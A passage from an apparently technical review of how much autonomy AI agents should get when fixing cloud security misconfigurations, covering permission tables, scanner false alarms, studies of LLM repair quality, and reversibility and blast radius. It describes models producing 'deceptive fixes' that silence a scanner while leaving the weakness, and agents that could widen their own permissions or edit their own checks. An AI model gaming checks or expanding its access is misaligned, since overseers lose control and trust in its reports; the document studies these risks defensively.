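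A different weakness of AWS's scopes is that they raise permissions and independence together, even though AWS notes that an agent can have wide permissions and little independence, or the reverse. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, points out that a read-only agent that monitors a system continuously has no clear place on this scale. It resembles Scope 1 in what it can change and Scope 4 in how it starts.

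Huang instead proposes a grid with access (read or write) on one axis and independence on the other, and multiplies the two to get a risk score. The grid is an improvement, but the scores are doubtful. A highly independent read-only agent scores 3 and an agent with write access that needs approval scores 2, although Huang argues in the same article that the read-only agent is safer.

### Automation sold as autonomy

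Mayoral-Vilches accuses security companies of selling automated tools as autonomous ones. An automated tool follows a fixed procedure, while an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. Buyers who confuse the two may stop supervising a tool that still needs supervision.

Mayoral-Vilches, who helps develop a rival system, uses as his main example XBOW, an AI tool that topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws. XBOW's makers called it "fully autonomous" and said it needed no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. They said this was to comply with the leaderboard's policy on automated tools, so the review doesn't prove that XBOW needed help. Still, a customer who took the advertising literally might skip a review that XBOW's own makers carried out.

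Mayoral-Vilches, writing in June 2025, rules out Level 5 for any system whose actions a person can veto. AI tools have become far more capable since then, but that doesn't settle the argument, because an organisation that keeps a veto has chosen to limit its tool's autonomy, however capable the tool is.

### Whether a higher level is better

Mayoral-Vilches adapts his levels from those for self-driving cars. Critics can fairly object that such scales make the top level, here Level 5, look like the goal, and so make an approval step look like a defect. Some of the guidance encourages this reading. AWS describes its scopes as an "evolution", and Huang's sample plan takes an organisation from a closely supervised read-only agent to full autonomy in two years.

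A higher capability level usually means a better tool, but a higher autonomy level only means less human involvement, which is good if people were adding delay and bad if they were catching mistakes. Feng and colleagues make the same point, and both ExxonMobil systems run below their ceilings by choice. Even the driving levels describe features rather than rank whole cars, so one car can operate at different levels depending on which feature the driver turns on.

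People also confuse capability with autonomy when they test tools. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues suggest giving an agent tasks with no help, then adding help until it succeeds. This measures how much involvement the agent needs, but a weak agent that needs help could get the same low rating as a strong one built to ask.

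### Setting autonomy by action and environment

Giving a whole tool a single autonomy level can hide its most dangerous permission. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* puts a tool in Scope 3 or higher if it can make any change without specific approval. An agent allowed only to add labels to test machines would therefore be in the same scope as one allowed to rewrite access policies in the live system.

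Microsoft's labels can mislead too. According to Microsoft, an agent with Reader permissions also gets a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription. In Review mode, the agent needs approval to change Azure infrastructure, but not to send emails or chat messages. A manager who hears "a Reader in Review mode" would probably not expect the agent to be able to close a security alert or email someone outside the company.

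Customers should also check the mode of each response plan. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, but lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans. An earlier Microsoft page gave Review as the default.

It is safer to decide separately for each kind of action in each environment. Engineers build software in development, rehearse its release in staging, and serve customers from production. Podala Narasimha combines these environments with four kinds of action:

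| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone |
| Propose, for example through a pull request | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone | Agent proposes, and a person reviews and merges |
| Act, by changing something directly | Agent acts alone | Agent acts and notifies | Person approves first |
| Delete | Person approves first | Person approves first | Blocked |

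The environment matters because the same restart might interrupt two engineers in development but thousands of customers in production. In Huang's example, an agent that manages configurations can make changes freely in development and testing but needs approval in production. Microsoft also recommends Autonomous mode for incidents in development and staging. This division focuses people's time where mistakes do the most harm, but neither source offers measurements to show that it prevents more harm than a single level of autonomy would.

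Podala Narasimha also recommends giving the agent a way to propose every change it could make directly. An agent that can open a pull request can do most of the work of a repair without any authority over the running system. Permissions should fit the current task, so an agent that both investigates outages and removes old test machines should not have its removal permissions while investigating an outage.

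"Act" is still a broad category. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes scoring each change separately, using a weighted sum of factors such as how many systems it affects, what extra privileges it needs and how sensitive the data is. In its examples, restarting a program that stores no data is level 2, while opening a firewall port is level 4. Scoring every change is more precise than using a table, but someone has to choose the weights, and an engineer can check a short table much more easily. A reasonable compromise is to start with the table and add exceptions for changes that are clearly more dangerous than others in the same row.

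Changes to permissions are the most important exception. The table has no row for them, and if they were treated as ordinary actions, an agent could make them on its own in development environments. Podala Narasimha's agents cannot edit permission rules, but other organisations that use the table should add a separate row for these changes, since an agent that can change permissions may be able to remove the limits the table sets on its other actions.

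### Small permissions that combine

Even a careful table may not show what several permissions allow together. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a machine can use. An agent might be allowed to start machines, attach existing roles to them and run commands on them. Each permission sounds routine, but together they let the agent attach an administrator's role to a new machine and run commands there as an administrator.

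*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that the same approved request can create a machine with narrow read access or one with broad powers, and the transaction record can be identical, so the danger is easy to overlook. But AWS requires separate permission to attach a role, so a security team can restrict which roles the agent may use. It should allow only roles no more powerful than the agent's own permissions.

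Write access to files can let an agent expand its own permissions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, coding agents can edit files in a user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because some files there control the agents' permissions, and editing those files could remove the requirement to ask.

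A security team therefore has to assess all the permissions together whenever it adds one, just as ExxonMobil graded its data system as a whole. Feng and colleagues apply the same principle in their proposal for autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and the certificate would need renewing whenever the agent gained a new tool or moved to a new environment.

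### The three findings

The table gives a sensible starting point for a public bucket. The agent can inspect the bucket in any environment. It can make the bucket private in development and staging, but in staging it also notifies the team. In production it prepares the change and waits for approval. It never deletes a production bucket, since making the bucket private is enough to stop strangers from reading it.

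An environment labelled "development" can contain resources that production depends on. For example, a live website may still load its images from a bucket that someone created in the development account years ago. Engineers should check for such dependencies before the agent gets freedom to act there.

Repairs to broad access policies need stricter limits. Permission to edit a policy usually includes permission to widen it, so an agent authorized to narrow a policy could also give itself more power. The safest arrangement, even in development, is for the agent to check which permissions an identity uses and propose a narrower policy through a pull request. A team might make an exception for an isolated account, provided that the agent cannot change its own identity's policies.

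Disabling a leaked access key, unlike deleting it, can be reversed, so the agent could do it without approval in development if the key gives no access outside that environment. In production, the table requires approval. It doesn't account for urgency, so the agent has to wait whether the key has been idle for a year or an intruder is using it to copy customer records.

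## Whether a finding is true and a repair works

An organisation might let an agent close public buckets in a development account without asking anyone. Whether that is wise depends partly on how often the agent is wrong. It may report a weakness that isn't there, or one that does no harm. Its repair may leave the weakness in place, or remove it and break something else.

### Four claims in one repair

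Suppose an agent reports that strangers can read a storage bucket, then makes the bucket private. The agent was right only if four claims are all true:

1. The bucket breaks the rule, because strangers really can read it.
2. The breach matters here, because the owner did not mean the files to be public.
3. The repair removes the weakness, so strangers can no longer read the files.
4. The repair breaks nothing else that people or programs rely on.

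Suppose a tool correctly reports that a storage bucket is open to the public and changes a setting to make it private. If the bucket holds a website's images, the repair keeps strangers out, but it also removes the pictures from the website, which the owner wanted public. If the bucket holds customer records, public access is a real problem, but the repair may fail because a second setting still lets strangers in.

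Small error rates add up across the four claims. If each is true 95% of the time when the earlier ones are true, all four are true about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. A scanner can test whether a setting breaks a rule, before and after a repair. Its results usually don't show what the owner intended, and they never show whether the website still loads. Researchers can easily run a scanner thousands of times, so most published tests measure whether a warning disappears.

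### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company has 10,000 cloud resources, of which 100 are dangerous. Its scanner detects 95% of the dangerous resources and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The scanner produces 293 findings, of which only 95, about one in three, are true. Its maker could still honestly advertise 98% accuracy, because the scanner classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 resources correctly. Most of the findings are false because harmless resources far outnumber dangerous ones.

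In general, let *b* be the share of resources that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous resources that the scanner detects, and *f* the share of harmless resources that it reports by mistake. Then the share of findings that are true is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If 1,000 of the company's resources were dangerous, 84% of the same scanner's findings would be true, but if only 10 were dangerous, fewer than 5% would be.

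A success rate from a neglected account therefore does not reliably predict the rate in a well-kept one. The rate also falls as a team repairs dangerous resources. If the company repairs all 95 and scans again, it gets the same 198 false alarms and no true ones, unless owners have recorded exceptions.

A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but an agent that repairs every finding without review responds to it by changing a working system. If one in ten of the 198 unnecessary changes interrupted a service, the company would have about 20 interruptions and at most 95 useful repairs.

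Serious weaknesses seem to be a small minority in practice. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) ran three scanners on 10,000 public configuration files and found 14,375 distinct misconfigurations. The scanners rated 1.54% of them as high severity and 60% as low. Those ratings come from fixed rules, so they don't show how many files were dangerous in actual use.

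### Some rules are much more reliable than others

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) tested its scanner on programs that connect AI models to outside tools, an area close to cloud configuration. It compared the scanner's output with labels that one person had assigned by hand to 414 cases. Overall, 56% of the reported problems were real. The labeller counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which lowered the figure.

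The share of reports that were real varied widely by rule. It was 79–93% for rules that look for a fixed pattern, such as a missing limit on a software version, but only 17–24% for rules that depend on how a program later uses a value. One of the rules in the second group concerned permissions with an asterisk. The scanner could detect the asterisk but not whether the program enforced the permission.

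A scanner can also avoid false alarms by reporting very little. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) tested scanners on 54 files that automate software building and release, in which researchers had found 448 weaknesses by hand. The scanner poutine found only 11% of the weaknesses it was meant to cover, and 57% of its reports were real. Another, zizmor, found 59% of the weaknesses it was meant to cover, but only 23% of its reports were real. A narrower scanner, frizbee, looks only for outside software that a file uses without specifying an exact version. It found 73% of these cases and made no false reports.

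Neither study covers cloud settings, but scanners for infrastructure-as-code files have a similar problem. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) reports that Glitch, a rule-based scanner for these files, raises many false alarms because its rules match too broadly.

A company should therefore measure each rule separately. A rule that detects a bucket's "public-read" setting is probably reliable about the setting. A rule against broad access policies will produce more findings that nobody needs to act on, because an asterisk in a policy is sometimes harmless or unavoidable.

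A language model can help by reading each finding in context before anyone acts on it. Suppose that in the invented company it keeps 90% of the true findings and discards 80% of the false ones. About 86 true and 40 false findings remain, so two in three are true, up from one in three. But about 14 dangerous resources go unreported, up from 5. That may be a good trade if the model only decides which repairs to apply automatically and leaves the discarded findings in the queue for people, but it is a worse one if the model closes them.

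### When the warning disappears but the weakness stays

A common way to test a repair is to run the scanner again and see whether the finding has gone. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) examined how much that test misses. The researchers gave three models the same Terraform files, each with the text of one Checkov finding, and asked for a minimal repair of that finding alone. Each model had one attempt per file and declined about a tenth of the files, which left 96 repairs per model and 288 in all. The researchers had planted the flaw in 28 of the 96 files, and the other 68 files came from public projects.

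The researchers then checked each repair in five ways. One check used Terraform's plan, a list of the changes it would make to the running system. Nobody applied any of the repairs. The results for the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were:

| Check | Repairs that passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The targeted finding has gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| The whole file produces no findings | 10 (10.4%) |
| Terraform accepts the file as valid | 87 (90.6%) |
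| Terraform can produce a plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| Researchers can compare the plan with the one for the original file | 37 (38.5%) |

The drop from 83.3% to 10.4% is weak evidence about the quality of the repairs. The prompt told the model to leave unrelated resources alone, so a model that followed instructions would often leave other findings unresolved. Many of the plan failures occurred because the researchers' isolated test system could not load everything the public projects needed.

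The more worrying result comes from the 37 repairs whose plans the researchers could compare, which people examined to see whether each weakness had gone. All 23 repairs of planted flaws were sound. Of the 14 repairs to files from public projects, three were sound, one still triggered the original finding, and ten passed the checks but left the weakness in place. Alsaid and colleagues call these ten "deceptive fixes". GPT-4o produced nine such repairs out of 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced eight, so the rates for the three models ranged from 57% to 71%. The term doesn't imply intent, and the researchers found no evidence that a model had deliberately evaded the scanner.

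One of their examples concerns an access policy:

1. The policy allows every storage action on every resource, and Checkov objects to the asterisk.
2. The model splits the policy into two statements. One names a specific resource, and the other keeps the asterisk.
3. Checkov no longer reports the targeted finding, and Terraform produces a valid plan.
4. The second statement still grants access to everything, so whoever had too much access before still has it.

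An agent that relied on the scanner to check its repair would close this finding and leave the company slightly worse off, because the excessive permission would remain and nobody would be looking for it.

In the tenth deceptive repair, the model moved a placeholder password in a file, but the file could still supply it as the default value. Similarly, deleting a leaked access key from a file stops the scanner from reporting it, but the key still works.

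### How much weight TerraProbe can bear

The main model's rate of deceptive repairs is very uncertain because it is based on only 14 repairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%. Nine of the ten deceptive repairs also involved the same rule. When the researchers added supporting files so that more plans would work, they could examine another 31 repairs to public projects. Of these, 28 were sound, three left the original finding in place, and none was deceptive. Across both sets, 10 of 45 repairs (22%) were deceptive.

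At least one of the nine access-policy repairs also looks better than the "deceptive" label Alsaid and colleagues give it. The original policy allowed every action in AWS's identity service, and the repaired one allowed only reading. The repaired policy still had an asterisk for resources, meaning it covered all of them, so an intruder could still list the company's users and roles but could no longer use the policy to change them. "Incomplete" would be a fairer label.

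Alsaid and colleagues identify the rule as CKV2_AWS_11 and describe it as a rule against asterisks in access policies, but in Checkov's own list that number belongs to a rule about recording network traffic. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes its rule with the matching number the same way. Checkov's rules against asterisks have different numbers, and their descriptions cover any statement in a policy, so they should still flag an asterisk that has been moved to a second statement. Someone would have to rerun the published repairs to determine which rule the models satisfied.

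*TerraProbe* is therefore better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens. Alsaid and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Low, Cheh and Chen, in which a system built on GPT-4 cleared 84.7% of Checkov's alarms. About a fifth of the apparent successes produced invalid files or did not address the misconfiguration. That is close to the combined rate of 22%, although the two studies count different failures.

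Whatever the exact rate, a team can test what an identity can do after the repair instead of checking how its policy is written. Alsaid and colleagues recommend a policy simulator, which works out whether a policy would allow a given request. They also publish a short filter that searches Terraform's plan for remaining asterisks. It catches all nine access-policy cases, but it also blocks repairs whose asterisks are legitimate.

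### What feedback from the scanner improves

An agent can try again when a check fails, and *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) measured how much this helps. The test used 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files from Checkov's test collection, each with a known flaw. Three models tried to repair every file under three sets of instructions, for 630 runs in all. A repair counted as verified if Checkov could read the file, no longer flagged the target rule, and flagged no new ones.

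| Model, on the 50 Terraform files | Told only to fix the misconfiguration | Told the rule and location | Given feedback and up to two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The single-attempt rates of 32–50% probably understate the models' ability. Under the vaguest instructions, a model had to guess which flaw was being scored and got no credit for repairing a different one. Scores fell when Chauhan named the rule and the location. Many files contain several faulty resources, and a repair failed if any of them still broke the rule, even if the model had repaired the one it was told about. Chauhan also made the models return the whole file in a stricter format, which may have introduced errors.

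Some failures, however, were plain mistakes. When asked to repair a file that defined unencrypted disks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead removed the machine's public internet address. An engineer in a hurry might accept this change because it looks like a sensible security improvement, but it left the disks unencrypted. The model added encryption on its second attempt, after receiving Checkov's feedback.

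Feedback helped some repairs much more than others. Across the three models, the verified rate for public exposure rose from 17% under the vaguest instructions to 94% with feedback. The rate for excessive access rose from 46% to 71%, and the rate for insecure default settings reached only 47%. These figures are rough because each category contained only five to twelve files, but they give a reason to approve each kind of repair separately. The choice of model also matters: on excessive access, Opus reached 88% and Maverick only 50%.

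Retrying takes little time or money. With Opus, a verified repair took about 15 seconds and cost under five cents. Most of the benefit came from the first retry. Opus repaired 17 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one more on its third.

The experiment's weakness is that it used Checkov both to give the model feedback and to judge the result. A model that retries until Checkov reports no problem will stop at any change that clears the report, whether or not it fixes the weakness. If the split access policy in *TerraProbe* cleared the rule without triggering another, this experiment would count it as a verified repair. The 92% therefore measures how often Opus's changes passed Checkov, and the share of weaknesses they removed could be lower.

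A second scanner that the model has not seen would be a better check on its repairs. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of AI-written infrastructure files, scanned all 1,196 files with three scanners from different companies because no single set of rules gives the same assurance. A repair agent could get feedback from one scanner while it works, with the other two used only to check the finished repair. This would expose repairs that exploit a quirk of the first scanner. It would not catch a weakness that all three overlook, so testing the access itself is a stronger check.

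### Repairs that undo earlier security

A model may undo one secure setting while fixing another. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied 5,968 sequences in which a model wrote Terraform files from a description, then revised them for up to five rounds in response to errors and Checkov's findings. They counted a regression whenever a security check passed before a round and failed after it.

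The result depends heavily on how they count, because one check can apply to several resources. Imagine a file with two buckets and a check that requires encryption:

- The loose count records a regression if at least one bucket passed before the round and at least one fails after it. This catches a repair that removes encryption from one bucket. But it also counts a file in which one bucket was encrypted and the other wasn't, and nothing changed.
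- The strict count records a regression only if both buckets passed before and both fail after. It misses the loss of encryption on one bucket.

Regressions appeared in 13.8% of sequences by the loose count and 3.3% by the strict count. The true figure for the 30 tracked checks should lie between the two. Some sequences ended before any repair, so the rates per round, 24.8% (loose) and 5.2% (strict), are more useful for judging a single repair.

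Agyekum and Santos treat the strict figure as their main estimate, but advise companies to investigate everything in the loose count. That seems right for a live system, because exposed customer records are a problem even if the company's other buckets are still private.

Rounds with a regression involved larger rewrites, changing 140 lines on average compared with 54 in other rounds. The usual cause was that the model dropped a security setting while reorganising resources, according to an automatic classifier whose results nobody checked by hand. About 37% of the lost checks passed again in a later round. The average share of checks passed rose from 73% at the start to 83% after three rounds, then barely changed, and Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three.

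Both models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, date from around the end of 2024, and they were revising files they had written themselves. A model asked to make a small change to an existing file has fewer chances to drop parts of it. In Chauhan's test, between 2% and 8% of the Terraform repairs made with feedback introduced a new finding. A company can reduce the risk further by rejecting any automatic repair that changes resources the finding did not mention.

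None of these counts includes damage to the service. Nobody in these studies ran the repaired systems, and scanners have no rule that checks whether customers can still pay. An agent that made a website's image bucket private would break the site's images but pass every check described so far. The finding would disappear, the plan would show one small change, no new finding would appear, and a test would confirm that the public had lost access.

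### High scores on Kubernetes files

The best results come from Kubernetes, where configuration files are usually simpler. Ghorab and colleagues asked six models to repair files containing 13,495 distinct misconfigurations. They counted a repair as successful if the repaired file matched Kubernetes' official format and three scanners found nothing wrong with it.

GPT-5.4 succeeded 44% of the time when given only the faulty file. Naming the type of misconfiguration raised this to 90%, and adding a description of the problem raised it to 91%. Ghorab and colleagues also added Kubecurity, a conventional program that corrects files to fit the official format before and after the model works on them. With it, GPT-5.4 reached 98.6%. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, rose from 14% with the file alone to 97.5% with the description and Kubecurity.

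Naming the problem helped here but hurt in Chauhan's Terraform test. The two results are compatible because a Kubernetes file often describes a single program, so a model that focuses on one named problem has few others to miss. In Chauhan's smaller Kubernetes test, Maverick's verified rate also rose, from 45% to 95%, when the instructions named the rule. Both Claude models repaired all 20 files either way.

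These scores depend on accurate findings. A model given a confident description of a false alarm will probably produce a neat repair for a problem that doesn't exist. Kubecurity adds another risk because it deletes invalid sections and fills in missing required fields with default values. The resulting file has the correct form, but a deleted section may have been a failed attempt to specify something the owner needed. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't show whether a repaired program behaves as it did before.

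People do not always make good repairs either. Ghorab and colleagues followed 73 Kubernetes projects from early versions to stable ones. Developers had corrected only 72 of the 336 misconfigurations, and 21 new ones had appeared. An imperfect tool may still make a company safer if its mistakes do less harm than the weaknesses it removes.

### What better models would and would not change

The most recent models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and stronger ones were available by December 2026. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, such as changing the wrong setting, and use feedback better. On Terraform, Opus and Sonnet differed by only two percentage points under the vaguest instructions but by 24 with feedback, so the stronger model seems to gain more from the feedback a good check provides.

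A better model can't recover facts that nobody has given it. If only an engineer remembers why a bucket is public, the model has to guess or get the reason from the engineer. A better model also doesn't fix a weak test. If the scanner accepts both sound and cosmetic repairs, a higher score doesn't show which kind the model is producing. Alsaid and colleagues suggest that stating the security goal in the prompt, for example that no policy may give anyone unrestricted access to all resources, could reduce cosmetic repairs. They did not test this, but it adds only one sentence to the prompt.

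### Evidence to require before a repair goes unreviewed

A company that removes the approval step should have separate evidence for each of the four claims, gathered on its own systems and for one kind of repair at a time.

| Claim | Evidence to require | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is broken | People have checked a sample of this rule's findings by hand | The scanner's overall accuracy |
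| The breach matters here | A trusted record shows what the owner intends | The scanner's severity rating |
| The repair removes the weakness | A test shows that the unwanted access now fails | A silent scanner |
| The repair breaks nothing else | The plan and a full scan show no unexpected change, and the service still works | A valid file |

The sample of findings should include some that the tool ranked low or closed, because a sample of only its repairs would not show what it missed. The record of intent should come from a source that outsiders cannot write to, because planted text can mislead an agent about a bucket's purpose. The tests should run outside the agent's control so that it cannot edit them or falsely report a pass.

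If a test cannot run, the repair should wait for a person. Under this rule, most of the main model's repairs in *TerraProbe* would have waited, since Terraform could not produce a plan for 58 of the 96. A company's own release system probably has the files and credentials that the researchers lacked, so many fewer repairs would have to wait.

A public bucket can meet this standard if the company keeps a list of the buckets that are supposed to be public. The agent checks that the bucket isn't on the list and makes it private. A separate program then checks that a request for a file without logging in is refused and that the main pages of the company's websites still load. If the company has no such list, the agent has to guess whether the owner meant the bucket to be public, so a person should decide.

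Repairs to a broad access policy are harder to verify. A simulator can confirm that the identity can no longer reach other teams' buckets, and that every action in last month's logs would still work. It can't rule out that something, such as a yearly job, will need the removed permissions later. Evidence on side effects therefore stays incomplete for months, which is a good reason to keep these repairs under review even when the model drafts them well.

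If a leaked access key has been successfully disabled, an attempt to log in with it should fail. Before disabling the key, the company needs to know whether a live service still depends on it. The best evidence that none does is that the service has moved to a new key and the old one has had no legitimate use since. An agent can check this in seconds, but only if the logs identify each program that uses the key, and a more capable model would still need that information.

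## Reversibility and blast radius

Some repairs will be wrong even when every test passes, so a tool's autonomy to make a repair should also depend on how much damage the repair would do if it were wrong. Blast radius is the set of systems and people that a wrong repair can affect. Reversibility is how completely and quickly someone can undo the repair and its consequences.

Reversibility and blast radius vary independently. An engineer can undo a bad change to a company's login service with one command, but until then nobody can log in. Deleting the only copy of one person's notes affects a single person, permanently.

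### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Reversing a configuration change doesn't always reverse its consequences. Suppose an agent removes a firewall rule that an online shop needs to reach its database, and an engineer restores the rule twenty minutes later. The firewall is exactly as it was, but some of the orders that failed in those twenty minutes are lost because the customers have bought elsewhere.

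*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, gives a similar example. A new release of a payment program stores data without clearing it. Memory fills up, payments slow down, and customers abandon their orders. Restarting the program helps for a while, and returning to the previous release removes the cause. Even then, the survey counts the service as recovered only once response times and queues are back to acceptable levels, and the abandoned orders are still lost.

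Labelling commands "reversible" or "irreversible" can hide this difference. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security-response system with three tiers of action. It classes quarantining an email inbox as reversible and disconnecting a machine from the network as irreversible. A single command can usually reconnect a machine, so the label makes sense only as a judgement about consequences, such as the work that stops in the meantime. The system must also write a script to undo every action it proposes, but no script can bring back data it has wiped. The experiments measured how well the system detected intruders and how fast it recommended a response, so they don't show whether the scripts work.

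The repairs for the three example findings are mostly easy to undo as actions:

| Repair | How to undo the action | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make a public bucket private | Restore the old setting | Visitors saw broken pages and left |
| Narrow a broad access policy | Restore the old policy | A yearly job missed its deadline |
| Disable a leaked access key | Enable it again | Customers' payments failed |
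| Delete a leaked access key | Impossible, so create and install a new key | Payments failed for longer |

The damage depends heavily on how long a mistake goes unnoticed. A website that loses its pictures will probably bring complaints within minutes, but a policy that is too narrow may do no harm until a yearly job runs.

Undoing a security repair also brings back the weakness. Re-enabling a leaked key that a payment service uses would restore payments, but also the intruder's access. It is often better to leave the repair in place and deal with its side effects, for example by giving the payment service a new key. If a bucket held both website images and customer records, an engineer could copy the images to a separate public bucket and keep the original private.

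Leaving a bucket of customer records open can cause irreversible harm, since nobody can recall copied files, while closing it takes seconds to undo. This is a strong argument for letting an agent close such a bucket quickly, provided the agent can tell customer records from website images.

### How engineers keep changes reversible

The simplest technique is a snapshot, a copy of the old state saved just before a change. It has to cover everything the change affects, and a snapshot of a bucket's settings doesn't contain the bucket's files. It also has to be kept long enough, which for a narrowed access policy means more than a year. And somebody has to be able to restore it, which AWS's agent could not do in Takayama's test.

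Changes made through pull requests leave a history, so engineers can restore an earlier version of a file, but this does not always restore the system. In the example from Yang and colleagues, editing a machine's type replaces the machine. Reversing the edit replaces it again, and the data on the original may be gone. If an agent instead repairs the running system directly without updating the file, the next Terraform run may put the insecure setting back.

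A dry run shows what a command would do without executing it. It catches invalid commands and can show that a small edit would delete something. But it can't warn that a website depends on a storage bucket, because the cloud platform has no record of that dependency.

Staged rollout limits the blast radius by applying a change to a small part of the system first. This is especially useful against repeated mistakes, such as an agent wrongly closing 200 buckets in a minute and breaking 200 websites. The agent could instead close one bucket, wait while a separate program checks the company's websites, then close five more if they still work. An access key can't be disabled for only some of its users, but a team can move programs to a new key one at a time before disabling the old one.

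With automatic rollback, a program undoes a change when health measures fall. Zhao and colleagues point out that a successful reply from the provider's software shows only that it accepted the command. They recommend stating in advance what must be true after the change, and undoing the change if it isn't. For the public bucket, one condition might be that the company's websites still load. If they don't, automatic rollback makes the files public again, so the company should allow automatic rollback here only if it already has good evidence that the files aren't sensitive.

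### Blast-radius checks in a working network

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes AI agents that repair routers, firewalls and other network equipment for a large cloud provider. Malik works at Microsoft Azure Networking. Before each repair, the system makes three checks:

- It works out which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong.
- It confirms that enough spare equipment is running to cover for the device.
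- It looks for other work in progress that could make the impact worse.

The system checks whether a repair conflicts with others, because two repairs can each be safe alone but harmful together, such as restarting both routers of a pair. If the estimated blast radius exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the repair and passes it to a person. It also saves each device's configuration before repairing it, limits how many devices can be under repair at once, and restores the old configuration if health checks fail.

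Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help. Fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, and none of those visibly affected customers. No repair exceeded its predicted blast radius. These results are impressive, but Malik doesn't give the number of repairs or describe individual failures, so an outsider can't tell how common serious mistakes could be without having appeared in the results. Networks also suit this approach unusually well because a second router can carry the traffic while the first restarts, whereas an access policy has no backup to take over while it is being repaired.

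Evidence from production is scarce. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 22 systems built on language models, not including Malik's, and found only two that made changes on their own authority. Neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production. The only such comparison the researchers found was of Narya, an earlier system that predicts failures and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Its developers measured the outcomes for fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of that evidence to Narya's narrow range of actions.

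### An agent built around undo

One of those two systems is STRATUS, an agent for repairing failed services on Kubernetes. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed it so that it may take only actions it can undo. It handles each attempted repair as a single unit:

1. Record the state of the system and how severe the problem is.
2. Run the repair, which may contain up to 20 commands.
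3. Measure the severity again.
4. Keep the changes if the severity is the same or lower. Otherwise, undo all of them.

Severity is a weighted sum of the numbers of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, and it counts as infinite if the whole system is down. Before a command changes a resource, the software stores the resource's old state so that the change can be undone. A simple program restores these states in reverse order. The tools refuse commands that can't be undone, or replace them with ones that can. For example, they move a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

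If undo works perfectly and only one agent changes the system at a time, this design guarantees that the system is never worse between attempts than when the agent began. Each attempt either ends at a severity no higher than where it started or is undone, so severity cannot rise from one attempt to the next.

The proof doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one illustration, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the agent gives up and restores it to 15. Customers who use the service in the meantime are exposed to the more severe problem, and the rollback doesn't recover the orders they abandon. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for anything outside the system. For example, restoring an earlier state can't recall a sent email.

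They tested three versions of the agent, all using GPT-4o, on 13 simulated failures:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undoing failed attempts | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries after undoing failed attempts | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Undo made the agent safer and much more successful, because each new attempt started from the original problem instead of the damage left by the last attempt. With only 13 failures, the exact rates are unreliable, but the gap between three and nine is large. A current model would probably solve more problems the first time and depend less on retries.

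The agent also repaired 9 of 18 failures in a second set of tests, but that result is less convincing. In eight of the problems, it took advantage of the fact that the simulated fault disappeared when the affected program restarted. A real misconfiguration would still be there after a restart.

Security repairs would need a different measure of severity, even if undo worked perfectly. Suppose an agent made a private bucket public. Customers would not complain, machines would stay healthy, and no alert would sound unless somebody had set one up. Measured severity would stay the same, so the agent would keep the change. If the agent instead disabled a stolen key and this interrupted payments, severity would rise, and the agent would re-enable the key, restoring the thief's access.

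### One score for reversibility and blast radius

STRATUS requires every action to be reversible, however few people it affects. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combine reversibility and blast radius in a single score. In their system, GuardedAct, a language model suggests several repairs for a failing service, and a simulation estimates the effects of each one. The score, called rollback confidence, is

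confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*).

*B* is the repair's blast radius. For each service within three connections of the target, the simulation multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of a simulated minute in which it is much slower or produces many more errors, then adds up the results. *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration. The last term, *r*, is a fixed reversibility score for each type of repair, from 0 (impossible to undo) to 1 (easy to undo).

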